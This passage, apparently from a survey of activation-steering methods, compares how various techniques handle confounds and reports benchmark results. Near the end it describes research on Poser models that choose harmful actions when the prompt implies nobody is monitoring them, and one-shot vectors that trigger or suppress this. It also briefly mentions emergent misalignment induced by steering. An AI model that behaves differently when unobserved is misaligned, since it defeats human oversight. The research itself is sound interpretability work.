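The boost to the target is the same in both rows, and the negatives determine only what the vector pushes down. If random negatives were spread evenly over a hundred concepts, each would lose only about 2%. Opposite negatives therefore make sense when the model would otherwise produce the opposite, as with rude replies in a politeness task. A topic such as weddings has no particular competing topic to suppress, so little is lost by using random text. Random text may also contain some of the target. By the same calculation, if a tenth of the negatives express the target, M for target tokens falls by a tenth, and a slightly larger α compensates for this.

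The lemma does not cover confounds, because contexts in its model have no style, length or author, but confounds do arise in the team's experiments on real models. Another model, Gemma 3 12B, wrote the 500 positive texts for each concept, following a template that asked for a definition and then first-person examples. The random negatives were 500 texts that the steered model produced from an empty prompt. The two sets therefore differ in author, format and grammatical person as well as in the concept. The opposite negatives came from the same writer and template as the positives, so they share all three. The predicted probability curves appeared with both kinds of negatives, but the team did not score the two kinds of vector against each other.

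### Using other classes to find the confounds

If a researcher has texts for several behaviours, each set can serve as background for the others. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) does this in the simplest case, with two behaviours. It takes one steering vector for each of two rival ethical frameworks and subtracts their average from both. This removes whatever the two vectors share, including the effect of being asked to reason by any framework, and leaves two opposite vectors.

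Contrastive Covariance Steering extends this to many classes and adds a filter. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, introduced it for data in which every text has a class label but no partner. The procedure for a target class t is:

1. Average the activations in each class, then average the class means. The result is the grand mean, μ_G.
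2. Subtract the grand mean from the target's mean: δ = μ_t − μ_G.
3. Compute a scatter matrix for each class, S = average of (h − μ_G)(h − μ_G)ᵀ over its texts. For any direction, this matrix gives the mean squared distance of the class from the grand mean along that direction. A class scores high if its texts vary along the direction or if they all sit to one side.
4. Form A = S_t − r · (average scatter matrix of the other classes), where r sets how heavily the others count.
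5. Find the k leading eigenvectors of A. These are the perpendicular directions along which the target's scatter most exceeds that of the others.
6. Project δ onto these directions, discard the rest, and rescale the result to length one.

Steps 1 and 2 amount to a difference of means with the other classes as background, so they are less novel than they look. With C classes, δ equals (C − 1)/C times the difference between the target's mean and the average of the other class means, and rescaling removes the factor. The new part is the filter, which finds unwanted directions from how the other classes vary and removes them by projection. StyliTruth also removes such directions by projection, but it needs style pairs to find them.

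### The planted-topic experiment

To test the filter, Xenos and colleagues skewed the topic mix of the training data for ten AxBench concepts. They clustered the instructions into five topic groups by their activations, then built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic.

Without the filter, the grand-mean vector had an AxBench score of 0.565 on the natural mix. On the skewed data it scored 0.306, and its cosine with the planted topic direction was 0.849, so it pointed mostly along the topic direction. The filtered vector scored 0.543 on the same skewed data, and its cosine with the topic direction was 0.071. Deleting the topic direction using topic labels gave a score of 0.583. The filter therefore achieved about 86% of the deletion's improvement over 0.306, without using topic labels.

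This is strong evidence for one kind of confound, which a small calculation can identify. If every target text is again (1, 1, 5), and there are so many other classes that the grand mean is practically their average, (0, 0, 5), then the unfiltered vector is (1, 1, 0). In this example, r and k are both 1.

- If the other classes vary widely in style, with half their texts at 2 and half at −2, the filter turns the vector almost entirely towards truth. Its cosine with the truth axis rises from 0.71 to 0.97.
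- If all the other texts have a style of exactly 0, their scatter along the style axis is zero. The filter has nothing to penalise, and the vector stays at (1, 1, 0).

The method thus removes a confound only if the other classes vary along it. The planted topic is a favourable case because topics vary in a general set of instructions. The filter does not remove a quirk that occurs only in the target's texts, such as a watermark, an unusual layout or one author's style, because it cannot distinguish the quirk from the target. It can also remove part of the target if other classes vary along that part.

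### How well it steers

Xenos and colleagues compared the method with six others on three models and four tasks: AxBench concepts, the Big Five personality traits, basic emotions and truthful answers to TruthfulQA questions. It scored highest of the steering methods in all twelve combinations of model and task, though sometimes narrowly. On personality in Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 83.1 and the runner-up 82.9. The table gives some of the results for Gemma 2 9B. The last part of this section covers Linear-AcT, one of the other methods, which matches whole distributions.

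| Method | TruthfulQA (0–100) | AxBench (0–2) | Personality (0–100) | Emotion (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Prompting | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Difference of means | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Linear-AcT | 81.6 | 0.48 | 76.7 | 51.6 |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

Prompting beat the new method on AxBench for all three models. The prompt only asked the model to incorporate the concept throughout its responses. On the other three tasks, the new method scored higher than prompting on every model, though the smallest margin was half a point (86.3 against 85.8, on personality in Qwen3 8B).

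The team also tested how much each part contributes on AxBench. Adding the filter raised the score of the ordinary difference of means by 0.28 to 0.36 and that of the grand-mean vector by 0.17 to 0.19. The full method beat the ordinary difference of means by 0.36 to 0.47. These differences imply that changing the background from AxBench's concept-free responses to the other concepts raised the score by at least 0.17 on its own, about as much as adding the filter afterwards.

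AxBench's concept responses and concept-free responses come from different models, which may explain this. The ordinary difference of means therefore includes the difference between the two models, and between text with a concept worked into it and text without. Responses for other concepts come from the same model as the target's and also have a concept worked into them, so subtracting them removes both differences.

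The method needs only a few other classes. In a separate test on 20 concepts, adding five to ten other concepts brought most of the benefit. The score was 0.811 with ten, peaked at 0.814 with twenty and was lower with fifty, perhaps because a large pool is more likely to contain concepts related to the target. The method also needs enough texts per class to estimate a scatter matrix, which Xenos and colleagues call a limitation when data is scarce.

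The reported scores are higher than a new user should expect, because the team chose k and r separately for each concept by cross-validation on the evaluation prompts and then picked the steering strength with the highest score. Unlike Wu and colleagues, they held out no prompts for choosing the strength. With k = 32 and r = 1 for every concept, the AxBench score was 0.61 on Llama and 0.70 on Gemma, well below the tuned 0.78 and 0.84 but still higher than the other steering methods' scores.

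The results on TruthfulQA are harder to explain. If the only classes are truthful and untruthful answers, their means lie equally far from the grand mean on opposite sides. With r = 1, the displacement then cancels out of A, and the filter keeps the directions along which truthful answers vary more than untruthful ones. The argument about confounds gives no reason to expect this to help, but the fixed setting scored 79.9 on Llama, compared with 51.8 without steering.

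Twenty-three people rated 296 responses from five of the conditions without knowing which condition each came from. Their ratings put the conditions in the same order as the judge model's did. They preferred the new method to each alternative on 58% to 67% of the instructions. People and the judge agreed poorly on fluency, with a rank correlation of 0.19, and most of the human fluency ratings were at the maximum.

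The method also remained effective in long conversations. Xenos and colleagues ran 30 conversations of 20 turns per method with Qwen3 8B and counted the replies that were both fluent and on concept. Between the first few turns and the last few, the share of such replies fell from 93% to 80% with the new method, from 91% to 71% with a system prompt, and from 36% to 10% with the ordinary difference of means. The steered model lost some fluency but kept to the concept, whereas the prompted model drifted from the concept while staying perfectly fluent.

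### Matching activations after the fact

Another approach starts with two unpaired sets and matches their activations automatically. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) used biomedical questions and answers from PubMedQA as the positive set and Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses, as the negative set. They took 8,192 examples from each. For every token in a positive response, they found the negative activation in the same batch with the highest cosine similarity and subtracted it from the token's activation. Because an activation reflects both the token and its context, subtracting a close neighbour should remove the token's contribution and leave a difference that reflects the context.

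Re-pairing texts one to one never changes the average difference, but this procedure can change it, because it uses every positive activation once and may use a negative one many times or not at all. The average of the matched differences is the target's mean minus a weighted background mean, in which the negatives that most resemble the target count most. In the toy model, suppose half the background is formal, (0, 1, 5), and half informal, (0, −1, 5). The plain background mean is (0, 0, 5), and subtracting it leaves the style in the vector. A formal target text, (1, 1, 5), has its nearest neighbour among the formal negatives, and the difference is (1, 0, 0), so matching removes the style without a hand-picked background.

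Matching can go wrong in two ways. If the background has no formal texts, the search finds no suitable matches and the formal style remains in the direction. And because the search minimizes all differences, whether they come from a confound or the target, it will pick any background texts that already show the target, and subtracting them removes the target too. For instance, Alpaca probably includes some health questions, which are the most likely matches for medical answers.

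Hiramatsu and colleagues used the matched differences to train a small sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a set of directions (16 here) and rebuilds each difference from a few of them. Language models then described how each direction changed the output and selected the directions that were relevant, distinct and true to their descriptions. In one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the four remaining directions stood for cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease. Hiramatsu and colleagues did not test whether an average of the matched differences steers better than an ordinary difference of means.

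Their measurements show that the plain difference of means can mix different concepts. They steered the model on 128 instructions, asked a language model to name the main concept that steering had added to each response, and computed the average similarity between the names. On the biomedical data, the difference of means scored between 0.14 and 0.21, depending on the model and layer, while the selected directions averaged between 0.33 and 0.46. Part of the gap comes from the selection, since applying it to randomly chosen differences also raised their scores.

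This measure shows how consistent a vector is, so a vector can score high and still represent the wrong concept. In one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the difference of means between unsafe responses (the positive set) and safe ones (the negative set) scored 0.50, above the average for the selected directions, but the vector represented cyberattacks. This ordinary topic confound made the vector more consistent.

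*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) matches clusters instead of single activations. In each chosen attention head, it sorts the positive and the negative activations into the same number of clusters, between two and six. It then pairs each positive cluster with a negative one so that the resulting directions agree with each other as much as possible. During generation, it picks one of these directions based on the current activation.

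Agreement between directions is a sensible criterion when a confound varies within both sets. Suppose the true texts form two clusters, with (truth, style) coordinates of (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the false texts form clusters at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Joining clusters of the same style gives the direction (2, 0) both times, so the directions agree perfectly. Joining clusters of opposite style gives (2, 2) and (2, −2), which are at right angles. The method therefore chooses the same-style arrangement, which cancels style. But if every true text is more formal than every false one, the extra formality appears in all the directions and increases their agreement, so the method doesn't remove it.

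IDEEA needs labels but not pairs, although some datasets in its experiments contained pairs. On TruthfulQA, it improved the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by an average of 9.9% over the best method with a single fixed direction. It built the directions from half the questions and tested them on the other half. Both halves come from the same benchmark, so any confound in the benchmark's answers would be in both.

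### Matching whole distributions

Adding a difference of means shifts one set of activations so that its mean matches another's, but does not change its spread. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends two methods, Linear-AcT and LinEAS, that try to match the spread as well. Both use a source set of texts with the unwanted behaviour and a target set with the wanted behaviour, and the texts do not need to be paired.

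They rely on optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. For a single coordinate the solution is simple: sort both sets of values and send the smallest to the smallest, the next to the next, and so on. Linear-AcT approximates this with a straight line for each coordinate,

h' = ωh + β

If a coordinate has the values 1, 2 and 3 on the source texts and 4, 6 and 8 on the target texts, the line is h' = 2h + 2, which reproduces the target values exactly. A difference of means would add 4 to each source value and give 5, 6 and 7, which have the right mean but too little spread. LinEAS uses the same kind of line but trains the lines in all layers together, because a change in one layer changes the input to later layers. Training reduces the distance between the steered source values and the target values, with both sets sorted.

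Matching more of the target distribution also copies more of its unwanted features. Suppose style varies between −1 and 1 in the source texts but is always 1 in the target texts. A difference of means adds 1 to the style of every activation, so the variation remains. The fitted line is h' = 1, which gives every activation the same style. Like a difference of means, the fitted line carries over unwanted differences in the average, but it also carries over differences in variation.

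Xenos and colleagues found mixed results when they compared Linear-AcT with the difference of means. Linear-AcT scored higher on personality in Llama 3.1 8B (82.9 against 75.2) and on AxBench in Qwen3 8B (0.58 against 0.41), but it scored lower on emotions in all three models, by 8.6 to 27.3 points. It also edits several layers, while the difference of means edits one.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues add a third unpaired set, the control set, of neutral text that steering should leave unchanged. In each layer, a logistic regression is trained to distinguish source activations from control activations. Its output, between 0 and 1, acts as a gate that scales the edit for each token, so ordinary text passes through nearly unchanged. When the team trained this gate together with LinEAS, they also had to penalise changes to the control texts, since otherwise the gate's output stayed close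 to 1 for every token.

The control set limits where steering acts but does not remove unrelated features from the direction. It also introduces another comparison, between the toxic source texts and the control texts. If the source texts are mostly about politics and the control texts are not, the gate can learn to open for politics, and steering will then also affect polite political text.

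## Getting the contrast from the model instead of from written pairs

A background corpus matches the target texts only on average, and someone has to choose it. A researcher can get an exact match by using the same text on both sides of the subtraction and changing the model between them. Other methods keep the model unchanged and generate the two sides automatically from the model's own mistakes, a template with two opposed words, or word lists that another model writes. All of these methods still need some human input, which can introduce confounds.

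### Causal-Steer: one text, two versions of the model

Wang and colleagues make the second version of the model with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap way to train a model further. Ordinary finetuning adjusts every number in a weight matrix W₀. LoRA leaves W₀ alone and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + BA

Here B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, which Causal-Steer uses, B and A together hold 65,536. Removing BA restores the original model.

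*Why Steering Works* (2026) treats LoRA and steering as two ways of adding a change to activations. LoRA's change depends on the input, while a steering vector is always the same, so a single vector may not reproduce everything a LoRA does. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), vectors distilled from a LoRA matched it in early layers on one task, but their results varied more and they generalised less well.

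Causal-Steer builds its vector in seven steps:

1. Collect texts in two styles, such as formal and informal. They don't have to match in content.
2. Train one LoRA on each set. A contrastive loss, added to the usual training, pulls the activations of same-style texts together and pushes the two styles apart.
3. Run each formal text through the model with and without the formal LoRA. Average the feedforward outputs over the response tokens and subtract. Do the same for the informal texts with the informal LoRA.
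4. Reverse the sign of the informal differences and pool them with the formal ones.
5. Find the eight principal components of the pool and discard everything outside them.
6. Take the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the differences. Outliers pull it less than they pull an average.
7. Rescale the result to length one, multiply it by α and add it to the feedforward outputs of layers 18 to 23 during generation.

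Step 3 cancels the content only if both versions process the same response. Wang and colleagues describe the response tokens as "generated". If each version generates its own response, the content no longer cancels exactly once the two texts differ.

Step 4 points all the differences the same way, so step 5 has the weakness that Zou and colleagues avoided by alternating signs. Step 5 keeps the style direction only if the strength of the style shift varies between texts, or if the calculation skips the usual subtraction of the average.

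### What Causal-Steer achieved

The main test was on conceptual complexity. The team took its training data from a question-answering corpus with graded difficulty levels, then steered answers to 100 questions from another dataset. GPT-4.1 rated the difficulty of each answer from 1 to 10. The table includes CLMI, a rival method that blends the weights of two LoRAs instead of extracting a vector.

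| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B, steered to complex | Qwen 2.5 7B, steered to simple | Llama 3.1 8B, steered to complex | Llama 3.1 8B, steered to simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Activation Addition, averaged over tokens | 8.00 | 2.85 | 6.62 | 1.97 |
| CLMI | 8.36 | 3.47 | 6.63 | 2.96 |
| Causal-Steer | 8.42 | 2.77 | 7.22 | 1.92 |
| Causal-Steer, trained on simple answers only | 8.40 | 2.80 | 7.81 | 2.16 |

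Causal-Steer has the widest range on Qwen, but its lead over the averaged version of Contrastive Activation Addition is small. In the ablations, using only the last token instead of averaging cut the difficulty of Qwen's complex answers from 8.42 to 4.26, while dropping the comparison between the two versions of the model cut it only to 7.90. Most of the effect therefore comes from averaging over tokens, which needs no LoRA.

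People saw a clearer difference than the difficulty ratings suggest. Three annotators compared answers to 50 questions without knowing which method produced each one. They chose Causal-Steer's complex answer as the best of three in 65% of cases, compared with 23% for averaged Contrastive Activation Addition and 11% for CLMI. Simplifying reduced scientific accuracy on Llama, where Causal-Steer's answers scored 4.06 out of 10 and CLMI's less simple answers scored 7.26.

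In the single-style setting, shown in the last row of the table, the team trained one LoRA on simple answers, with no contrastive loss, and used a negative α to get complex answers. This requires human-supplied examples of only one style, with the model's ordinary behaviour as the reference. The results were about as good as with two styles. ReFT, a rival method that learns an edit to the activations, broke down when the team reversed it. Wang and colleagues suggest that ReFT learns the gap between the model and the dataset, while their method learns the style itself. But their vector is also a difference between an adapted model and the original, so this doesn't explain why only their method can be reversed.

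GPT-4.1 rated Causal-Steer's formal answers 8.61 out of 10 for formality and its informal ones 2.22. The best scores among the other methods were 7.58 and 2.30, each from a different method. Its detoxification vector lowered the toxicity of Llama 2 7B Chat's continuations of toxic prompts from 0.181 to 0.061, while the best of the other methods reached 0.088. Perplexity fell slightly, from 13.7 to 13.0, so by that measure the text was no less fluent.

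### What a LoRA absorbs from its corpus

Using the same text twice removes that text's topic from the difference. It does not remove the topic of the corpus that trained the LoRA. Suppose an activation has the coordinates (formality, law, offset), and every text in the formal corpus is a contract. Training then teaches the model to be more formal and more legal. For a plain recipe, the difference is

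(1, 1, 5) − (0, 0, 5) = (1, 1, 0)

The subtraction removes the effect of the recipe but leaves that of the contracts. The resulting direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the formality axis, the same as for a confounded set of pairs. The confound is also harder to spot, because the texts used in the subtraction are perfectly matched.

If only the formal corpus is about law, the contrastive loss doesn't remove the topic, because law separates the two corpora as well as formality does and the loss rewards the LoRA for representing it. A second corpus helps remove traits that both corpora share. If both consist of short answers, both LoRAs learn brevity, and reversing the sign of one set of differences makes the two brevity shifts cancel in an average. They may not cancel in a geometric median, because when the differences form two tight clusters, the median sits in the larger one. Even a small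 imbalance in cluster size can therefore bring the shared trait back. The single-style version has no second corpus, so it keeps every trait that distinguishes its corpus from the model's usual output.

The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* by Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025). They studied 33 models finetuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the activation differences at each of the first five tokens. Adding such a difference to the finetuned model made its answers to everyday requests resemble the finetuning data. For example, the steered financial-advice model promoted high-growth stocks when asked for a joke.

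A language-model agent with access to these differences identified the general subject of the finetuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only question the models, up to 50 times, did so for 39%. Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting, since a model can predict a narrow corpus better by representing its subject all the time. Removing the direction made predictions worse on the finetuning data in all three models tested and better on ordinary text in two of them.

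These experiments steered the finetuned model, whereas Causal-Steer adds its vector to the original model, and their corpora were much narrower than a typical style corpus. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) added a LoRA difference to the original model. A vector from insecure-code training affected answers far beyond programming but put less code into them than the finetuned model did. Extracting a vector may therefore filter out some of the corpus's subject matter.

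Causal-Steer's experiments don't settle how much. CLMI's answers copied the length and structure of its training data, at about 100 tokens, so those LoRAs learned more than style. Causal-Steer's answers ran to about 500 tokens, but the limit was 512, which may have hidden other effects of the vector on length. The formality and toxicity data came from parallel corpora. For each pair of sentences, GPT-4.1 wrote one question and adapted the two sentences into answers with the same meaning. The two sets therefore have the same mix of topics, even though the method ignores the pairing. A real test would train the formal LoRA on one topic and the informal LoRA on another, as Xenos and colleagues did when they planted a topic in unpaired data.

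Minder and colleagues also found that mixing in one ordinary web text for every ten finetuning texts greatly reduced the traces. With two ordinary texts for each finetuning text, steered output was about as similar to the training data as unsteered output was. The added texts sometimes made the model learn the intended material less well, most of all in a small Llama model. Someone training a LoRA for style can get a similar benefit by varying the topics in the corpus.

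### Painless Activation Steering: contrasts from an answer key

Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, build the contrast from any multiple-choice dataset with an answer key. They run the model on a training split, sort the questions by whether it answered correctly, and compute the difference in mean activations at the last token. They use a validation split to choose the layer and steering strength. The procedure takes under two minutes for a dataset of 4,000 questions. They tried three ways of building the two sets being contrasted.

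| Variant | Positive texts | Negative texts |
|---|---|---|
| Full question | Questions the model got right, with all the options | Questions it got wrong, with all the options |
| Chosen answers | Questions it got right, with its answer | Questions it got wrong, with its answer |
| Wrong only | Questions it got wrong, with the correct answer | The same questions, with its own wrong answer |

If the model answers "London" when asked for the capital of France, the wrong-only variant contrasts the question followed by "Paris" with the question followed by "London". These are ordinary matched pairs, except that they come from the answer key and the model's mistakes. The other two variants put different questions on each side, so their vectors also contain any differences between easy and hard questions, including topic and length.

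Cui and Chen tested 18 tasks on three models, with 15 random splits per task. The wrong-only variant raised accuracy by an average of 10.1 percentage points on ten tests of social bias and by about 5 on three tests of moral judgement. On knowledge and reasoning tasks, the method raised a DeepSeek model's scores by 3 to 7 points but barely changed the other two models' scores. They conclude that the method suits changing a model's behaviour but cannot replace training for knowledge or reasoning.

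The largest reported gain, 34.8 points on "alignment", is doubtful. The abstract credits it to the variants built from the model's own answers, but in the detailed results only the full-question variant has a matching gain. The figure averages TruthfulQA with a test of sycophancy, and the sycophancy results are impossible as printed. For all three models, adding the full-question variant's gain to the accuracy without steering gives more than 100%; in one case, the sum is 54% plus 51 points. On TruthfulQA alone, that variant's gains were 21 to 33 points.

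An answer key can also define the target badly. In the sample sycophancy question, a liberal user asks how much remains to be done for equal rights, and the "correct" answer is "Nothing at all". Because this answer is correct only in that it disagrees with the user, a vector built from the key may make the model contrary instead of independent. In four of the ten sample questions on bias, the right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. If most of a model's mistakes are on such questions, the wrong-only vector will mainly encode abstaining. Steering with it would raise overall accuracy but make the model less likely to answer questions that do have an answer.

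Side effects were mostly small for the bias vectors but large for the two alignment tasks. Averaged over models and variants, MMLU accuracy fell by 21 points with the sycophancy vector and 13 with the TruthfulQA vector. The validation search had chosen strengths as high as 32 because it was based only on performance on the target task. Limiting the strength to 5 reduced the average MMLU drop for the two alignment tasks to 9 points.

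### AntiPaSTO: two words and a trained transformation

*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) reduces the written contrast to two words. A program inserts "honest" or "dishonest" into a template, producing prompts such as "You are honest" and "You are dishonest", each followed by the same question or statement. The model processes both prompts without generating an answer, and nobody labels any answer as preferred. A person still has to choose the words and the template, and afterwards needs a small validation set to find out which sign of α corresponds to "honest".

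Clark uses these pairs to train a transformation of the model's weights, rather than averaging the pairs' differences. Singular value decomposition splits each chosen weight matrix into input directions, strengths and output directions. The trained transformation rotates the input directions and changes the strengths. Setting α to 1 applies both changes, and setting it to −1 reverses them.

Let d be the activation for the honest prompt minus the activation for the dishonest one in the unsteered model. Let δ₊ and δ₋ be the changes in this difference when α is 1 and −1. The core of the objective is to make the following product as negative as possible:

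cos(δ₊, d) × cos(δ₋, d)

If one setting widens the gap along d and the other narrows it, the product is 1 × (−1) = −1. If both widen it, the product is 1, and if the changes are at right angles to d, the product is 0. Another factor discourages changes outside a small set of relevant directions.

This objective explains why Clark trains a transformation instead of a fixed vector. A fixed vector added to both activations would cancel in their difference, so δ₊ and δ₋ would be zero at the layer where it is added. The objective also concerns only the gap between the two prompts, so it doesn't require a prompt that mentions neither word to move towards honesty. Whether that happens has to be tested.

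A coherence constraint stops training from separating the activations by wrecking the text. It limits the total variation distance between the steered and unsteered next-token probabilities, which is the share of probability that moves from some tokens to others. The limit is

0.3 × √(H + 0.1)

where H is the entropy of the unsteered probabilities, a measure of the model's uncertainty. When the model is certain (H = 0), about 9% of the probability may move. When H is 2, the limit is about 43%. Changes within the limit cost nothing, and the penalty rises steeply beyond it. A second constraint requires the two settings of α to shift the model's preferences in opposite directions. In an ablation on Gemma 3 1B, removing the coherence constraint cut the main score from 21.4 to 5.2, and replacing the transformation with a LoRA cut it to 1.0.

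Clark trained on 800 pairs and tested on 1,360 moral dilemmas in which honesty conflicts with other values. The score, from 0 to 100, rises when answers flip in the intended direction and falls for other flips. On Gemma 3 1B, AntiPaSTO scored 31.2, a simple prompt 4.5 and a prompt written by another language model 13.0. Activation Addition scored 0 because it flipped no answers, which suggests its strength was too low for a fair comparison. On Llama 3.1 8B, AntiPaSTO scored 9.4 and prompting 19.9, even after Clark had searched for better settings.

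These scores are weak evidence that the transformation isolates honesty. On Gemma 3 1B, it flipped 30% of the answers about honesty but 47% of the answers to control questions, such as sums and favourite colours. Simple prompting flipped 13% of the controls. Similarly, on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, moving α from −1 to 1 shifted the average score by 0.8 on honesty, 1.0 on mathematics and 1.6 on arbitrary preferences. The paired prompts share a template and are almost identical, so topic and length can't explain this. However, one of the two contrasting words is praise and the other is an insult, so they differ in more than honesty. The training may also have found a change that affects yes-or-no answers in general.

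### AutoLexSteer: contrasts from clue lists

*AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) automates the contrast for single words, which have no natural pair of opposite responses. To steer a model from "treasury" to "bank", the program prompts the model to guess a word from a list of clues. The positive list might be "money, finance, teller, account" and the negative list "money, finance, bonds, reserve". The shared clues keep the topic the same, and the others distinguish the two words.

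The person supplies only the target word. WordNet, a database that links words by meaning, provides related words to steer away from, and GPT-4o discards unsuitable ones and writes 500 pairs of lists for each word pair. Four filters then remove about three-quarters of them:

- A rule-based filter rejects lists that reveal the answer, use vague clues or differ in length by more than two tokens.
- GPT-4o checks that the clues fit.
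- A classifier tests whether the model's activations distinguish the positive lists from the negative ones.
- The last filter merges near-duplicates.

The steering vector is the average difference at the final token. On Llama 3.1 8B, the team steered sentence completions towards 15 common nouns, and GPT-4o scored each from 0 to 2 for how clearly it shifted to the target. Sentences that called for the target word scored 1.28, sentences that called for the related word scored 0.66, and unrelated sentences scored 0.18. The related-word score is the main test, because the first group already leads towards the target without steering. A baseline made from the model's word embeddings scored 0.21 on the related-word sentences and harmed fluency much more. Averaging the vectors from five related words raised the related-word score to 0.79, and the averaged vector scored 0.59 on held-out related words.

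The same format also worked for steering behaviour in a small experiment, although people had to choose the words to steer away from. For refusal, the words were "comply", "explain" and "roleplay". The vector raised the refusal score on harmful requests from 0.46 to 1.66, compared with 1.36 for Contrastive Activation Addition. On harmless requests, where refusing is a mistake, the scores were 0.28 and 0.58.

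The length rule removes a known confound before it reaches the vector, which few automated methods do. The classifier filter, however, keeps lists that the model can tell apart for any reason, so a confound makes a pair of lists more likely to pass. For example, the distinguishing clues for "clinic" include "appointment" and "checkup", while those for "hospital" include "emergency" and "surgery". The resulting vector may make a medical scene less urgent as well as moving it from a hospital to a clinic.

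## Optimising a steering vector on one or a few examples

Most of the methods described so far compute a steering vector by subtracting activations. A researcher can instead choose a prompt and a response, then optimise the vector until the model, with its weights unchanged, is likely to write that response. This needs no second text, so it can run on a single example. However, many different vectors make the same response likely, and they can have different effects on other prompts.

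### The loss and one update

Let x be the prompt and y the wanted response, made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The loss is

L(v) = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; h' = h + v)

where the sum runs over the response tokens and the model computes with v added at the chosen layer. The loss falls as the response becomes more likely. The optimiser could keep lowering it by making v longer, and a very long vector ruins other text. A norm limit, ‖v‖ ≤ R, caps the length. One update has four steps:

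1. Run the model on the prompt and response with v added, and compute L.
2. Work back through the layers to find the gradient ∇L, the rate at which L changes with each number in v.
3. Take a small step against the gradient, v ← v − η∇L, where η is the learning rate.
4. If v is now longer than R, multiply it by R/‖v‖.

In the toy model, suppose the wanted response is a true statement in formal prose and its log-odds are 2·truth + 2·style − 2. The activation is (0, 0, 5) and v starts at zero, so the response has a probability of 12%. The gradient is (−1.76, −1.76, 0). With η = 0.5, the gradient step gives v = (0.88, 0.88, 0) and raises the probability to 82%. The length of v is now 1.25, so if R is 1, the last step shrinks v to (0.71, 0.71, 0) and the probability falls to 70%.

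The result has a cosine of 0.71 with the truth axis, the same as for the confounded pairs. The vectors (1.41, 0, 0) and (0, 1.41, 0) would also give 70%, although the first changes only truth and the second only style. Both are longer than 1, so the norm limit excludes them and favours the mixture, because the shortest vector that reaches a given loss has a component along every feature that makes the response likelier.

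A second positive example can fix this. If the researcher adds a true statement in informal prose, its gradient pushes style in the opposite direction, and the two style components cancel. A few positive examples can therefore replace contrastive pairs, provided they vary in the confound.

### Where the method began

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, introduced the technique to make GPT-2 write exact sentences. They optimised a separate vector for each of 256 sentences from films, books, news and Wikipedia. When they added the vector at layer 6 or 7 of 12, the model reproduced the sentences perfectly or almost perfectly, even if they added it only at the first token. Adding it to the embeddings or just before the output mostly failed. (Their printed pseudocode adds the gradient in step 3; lowering the loss requires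 subtracting it.)

A vector of 768 numbers can therefore be specific enough to make a model produce one particular sentence, so a low loss on the training example is no evidence that the vector represents a behaviour rather than just that response.

Subramani and colleagues got more general vectors by taking a difference of means between unpaired sets. They subtracted the mean vector for 100 sentences of one sentiment from the mean for 100 of the other. Adding the result at a strength of 2 turned "the taste is excellent!" into "the taste is unpleasant." At a strength of 1 the sentence did not change, and at 1.5 the output degenerated into repetition.

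### Testing a vector from one example

Dunefsky and Cohan (2025), in *One-shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-Relevant Behaviors in LLMs*, asked whether a vector optimised on one example also works on other inputs. They were considering a model that behaves well on almost every prompt. Researchers can't collect contrastive pairs for such a model if they don't know which prompts make it misbehave.

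They used three variants of the objective. Promotion raises the probability of a wanted response, as above. Suppression lowers the probability of an unwanted one, and mixed steering does both. Shi, Yang and Liu (2026), in *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*, adopt the mixed variant and write the suppression part as

L₋(v) = −Σ log(1 − p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; h' = h + v))

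Each term grows without limit as p approaches 1, so the largest penalties fall on the tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability. In an unwanted response, these may be function words or the end of a name rather than the words that express the behaviour.

Mixed steering reintroduces a contrast. In the toy example, a researcher could use a single matched pair, promoting a formal true answer and suppressing an equally formal false one. Extra formality would make both answers more likely, so the style gradients from promoting one and suppressing the other oppose each other.

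The main test used a model from Poser, a set of models that Clymer and colleagues trained to choose between a harmful and a harmless action in role-playing scenarios. Half always choose the harmless action, while the others choose the harmful one when the prompt implies that nobody is monitoring them. Dunefsky and Cohan took one model of the second kind and optimised each vector on a single prompt on which the model behaved well.

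Adding the best vector made the model switch to the harmful action on 93.4% of the prompts where it had behaved well. Subtracting it made the model switch to the harmless action on 83.4% of the prompts where it had behaved badly. Switches in the wrong direction were rarer, with adding the vector leading to harmless actions on 15.9% of the bad-behaviour prompts and subtracting it leading to harmful actions on 1.1% of the good-behaviour prompts. When Clymer and colleagues earlier tried Contrastive Activation Addition with only the well-behaved prompts, both adding and subtracting the vector produced harmful choices.

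The low rate of wrong switches matters as much as the high rate of right ones, because a vector that represented something like "give the other answer" would also turn every harmless choice into a harmful one. At later layers, Dunefsky found a vector that reversed the model's choice between A and B on every prompt. The 93.4% is still optimistic, because it comes from the best of several vectors for a single model.

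### How much depends on the example

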